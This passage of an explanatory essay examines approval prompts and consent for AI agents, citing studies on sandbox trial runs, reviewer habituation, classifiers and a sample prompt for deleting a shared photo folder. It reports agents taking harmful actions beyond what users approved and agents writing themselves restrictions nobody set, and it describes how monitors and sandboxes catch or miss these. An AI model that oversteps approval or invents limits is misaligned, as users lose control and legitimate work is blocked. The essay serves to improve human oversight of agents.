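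*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best direct comparison of prediction with a trial run. In its example, the command `make clean && make` deletes only replaceable files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another. Like `npm test`, the command runs whatever the project has stored under that name.

The Caper system runs the command in a sandbox and gives a model a short report of what happened. The model then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. In tests on 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of these.

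Systems that read only the text tended to block both the dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. Giving the model predicted effects reduced harm but not these false alarms, while giving it observed effects reduced both. This is good evidence that a trial run can establish more than a prediction can. But each system attempted each task only once, and a model made the decisions, so the study doesn't show how a person would use the same report.

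Caper also keeps the sandbox offline, because restoring a copy can't bring back data that has already been sent out. It can report an attempted transfer, but not what the recipient would have done with the data. Horowitz and Heer list other effects that a copy of the files won't capture, including print jobs and changes to the clipboard or running programs.

Comparing the explanation with the outcome can't help the user who has just lost her photos, but it can help later users. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) specify the approved outcome before the action runs, then compare it with the lasting changes. They also record how many times each change occurred, so a second payment would stand out even if the user had approved the first. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) similarly looks for effects beyond the approved command, in 11 runs taken from public software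 projects. With enough such comparisons, a developer could publish an error rate for its explanations.

Omission is the hardest error to catch because most checks test whether a statement is true. To find what a prompt leaves out, a reviewer or a program has to look for each effect in the prompt. Caper's report helps by counting the events it leaves out. For one command, it reduced a 165 KB record to 3.4 KB, so an approver needs to know that most of the record is missing.

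### Which consent standards carry over

The requirement to disclose material information carries over well, because it depends on what matters to the person rather than on anything specific to medicine. The requirement to use plain language also carries over. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, favors a spoken notice or a brief statement in the patient's language over a long technical form that achieves disclosure "in name only". It also says patients should learn of their right to have a person review the result.

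European data protection law also requires companies to be able to prove that users consented and to let them withdraw that consent. But a complete record of a prompt and its answer proves only what the user saw and clicked. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests ways to find out whether reviewers are really checking what they approve. A firm would measure how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit proposals. It would also insert incorrect proposals, which the software would block before they could do harm. Inserting errors suits employees whose job is to review an agent's work. A family would probably find fake requests to delete its photos upsetting, so a consumer company should test its prompts on volunteers.

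Users who withdraw consent need two controls with different names. "Stop letting the agent delete files" ends a permission, while "Restore this folder" reverses an action. A user who presses only the first, expecting it to restore the folder too, may lose the photos when the recovery period ends.

Other parts of medical consent depend on the doctor, who owes the patient professional duties. A court can ask whether responsible medical opinion supports leaving a treatment out of the options presented. An agent has no professional duties, and no body of professional opinion exists against which to judge its omissions. If it proposes deleting the folder without mentioning a larger storage plan, only its developer's choices and its own output explain the omission. Data protection law doesn't supply the missing duties, because it regulates organisations and largely doesn't apply to private users.

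The largest difference is frequency. Most people consent to surgery a few times in their lives, but an agent may ask for consent dozens of times a day. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Reviewing code involves the same kind of repeated judgement as giving consent, though the two are not the same.

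A method that works before a single surgery can therefore fail when it is repeated often. Asking a patient to explain the risks in her own words takes a few minutes. An agent that asked its user to do the same before every action would be unusable, though it could ask a single question before the rare action that would cause a permanent loss. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* also predicts, from experience with cookie banners, that requiring explicit consent for every decision will fail.

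### The full prompt for the shared folder

For the folder of photos, a prompt that covers all seven items might look like this. The names, date and size are invented.

```
Delete the shared folder "Lake house"?

You asked:         "Get me more storage."

If you delete the folder, 412 photos disappear for you, Ana, Ben and Priya, and you get 9 GB of space today. You can restore the folder until 14 March, but after that nobody can.

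Not known:         Whether Ana, Ben or Priya have their own copies.

If you keep it:    The agent will leave all shared folders alone and
                   show you the price of a larger plan.

A yes covers only this folder.

         [Delete for all 4 people]     [Keep the folder]
```

Each statement needs a source other than the agent's word:

| Statement | Source that would verify it |
|---|---|
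| "Get me more storage" | The user's message, copied by the harness |
| 412 photos | A count from the storage service, repeated just before the deletion |
| Ana, Ben and Priya | The folder's current sharing list |
| 9 GB today | The folder's size, and the service's rule on whether deleted files still use space |
| 14 March, and nobody afterwards | The service's rules for this account, and a trial restoration of a test folder |
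| Copies not known | The harness's record of the checks it ran |
| What happens after "Keep the folder" | A harness rule that blocks deletions in shared folders during this task |
| A yes covers only this folder | The identifier in the tool call, which the agent must not be able to change |

The prompt quotes the request and leaves the user to judge whether the deletion fits it, because she knows what she meant. If the storage service can't confirm one of the other facts, that fact belongs under "Not known". The date is better than "30 days" because she doesn't have to work out when the period ends.

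One question would test whether she understood: "It is 20 March and Ben wants to look at the photos. Can he?" The correct answer is yes, but only if someone kept a copy. If she says Ben still has the folder, she missed that the deletion affects him. If she says she could restore it for him, she missed the deadline. The question describes a new situation, so she can't answer by repeating a line from the screen.

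The 90-word prompt takes about 27 seconds to read at 200 words a minute. That is reasonable before deleting 412 photos shared by four people, but too long for the fortieth request of the afternoon. Nobody has tested the prompt, and users might skip the middle and read only the buttons, so the delete button is labeled "Delete for all 4 people".

### Better prompts, fewer prompts or fixed limits

Researchers and companies disagree about whether to improve prompts, show fewer of them, or rely on limits that don't need the user's consent.

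The experiments that tested better explanations support improving the prompts. With the consent ledger, people approved less than half as many unsafe requests as with an ordinary prompt, and wallet users refused far more malicious transactions when they had an explanation. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) calls previews and simulation "the last defensive layer" before an irrevocable transaction. However, participants made only a few decisions, and about half of the requests they saw were dangerous. Yan's participants also approved many unrequested actions that the prompts described clearly.

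Anthropic argues for asking users less often. In its test with planted dangerous commands, paid testers refused 13.6% and its classifier blocked 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because a model graded the sessions and users were not randomly assigned to the two modes.

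Anthropic also reports that users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This may be partly because plans contain more to disagree with, but users may also give more thought to a single question about a whole plan than to thirty about its steps.

Some approval prompts are unnecessary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that agents' notes to themselves sometimes contained restrictions that nobody had set. Replacing the instruction "Some actions need approval" with a more precise sentence cut the share of notes with invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks, while requests for approvals that the task required stayed about the same.

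A classifier that detects dangerous actions well can still approve an action the user doesn't want. Deleting a folder, for example, is an ordinary action, and no general rule can determine whether a particular user would rather pay for more storage. Automatic review can also hide the decision from the user, which is Michael and Roesner's main objection to it.

Fixed limits work even when nobody is paying attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's finding that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But a sandbox protects only what its settings cover. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because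 someone has to configure each new capability.

Yan's data show how limits can both help and hinder users. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the agent should never take a particular unrequested action, but then set a rule to "ask". When the prompt appeared, participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. A "never" rule would have held them to their first answer, although some may have had good reasons to change it. The "never" rules that participants did set also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

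Bad prompts can also undermine the other protections. Of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports of misused file access, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Better wording would not have helped those users, because they no longer saw any prompts. They needed fewer prompts, or a limit that stayed in place after they stopped reading them.

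The findings fit together better if whether the agent asks the user depends on the action. Hardly anyone wants an agent to publish their passwords, so a fixed limit can prevent that without a prompt. Temporary files that software can restore exactly don't need a prompt either. The shared folder does, because the right answer depends on what the photos mean to four people and on whether one of them would rather pay for storage. The user is also more likely to read that prompt if the agent hasn't already asked her about the temporary files.
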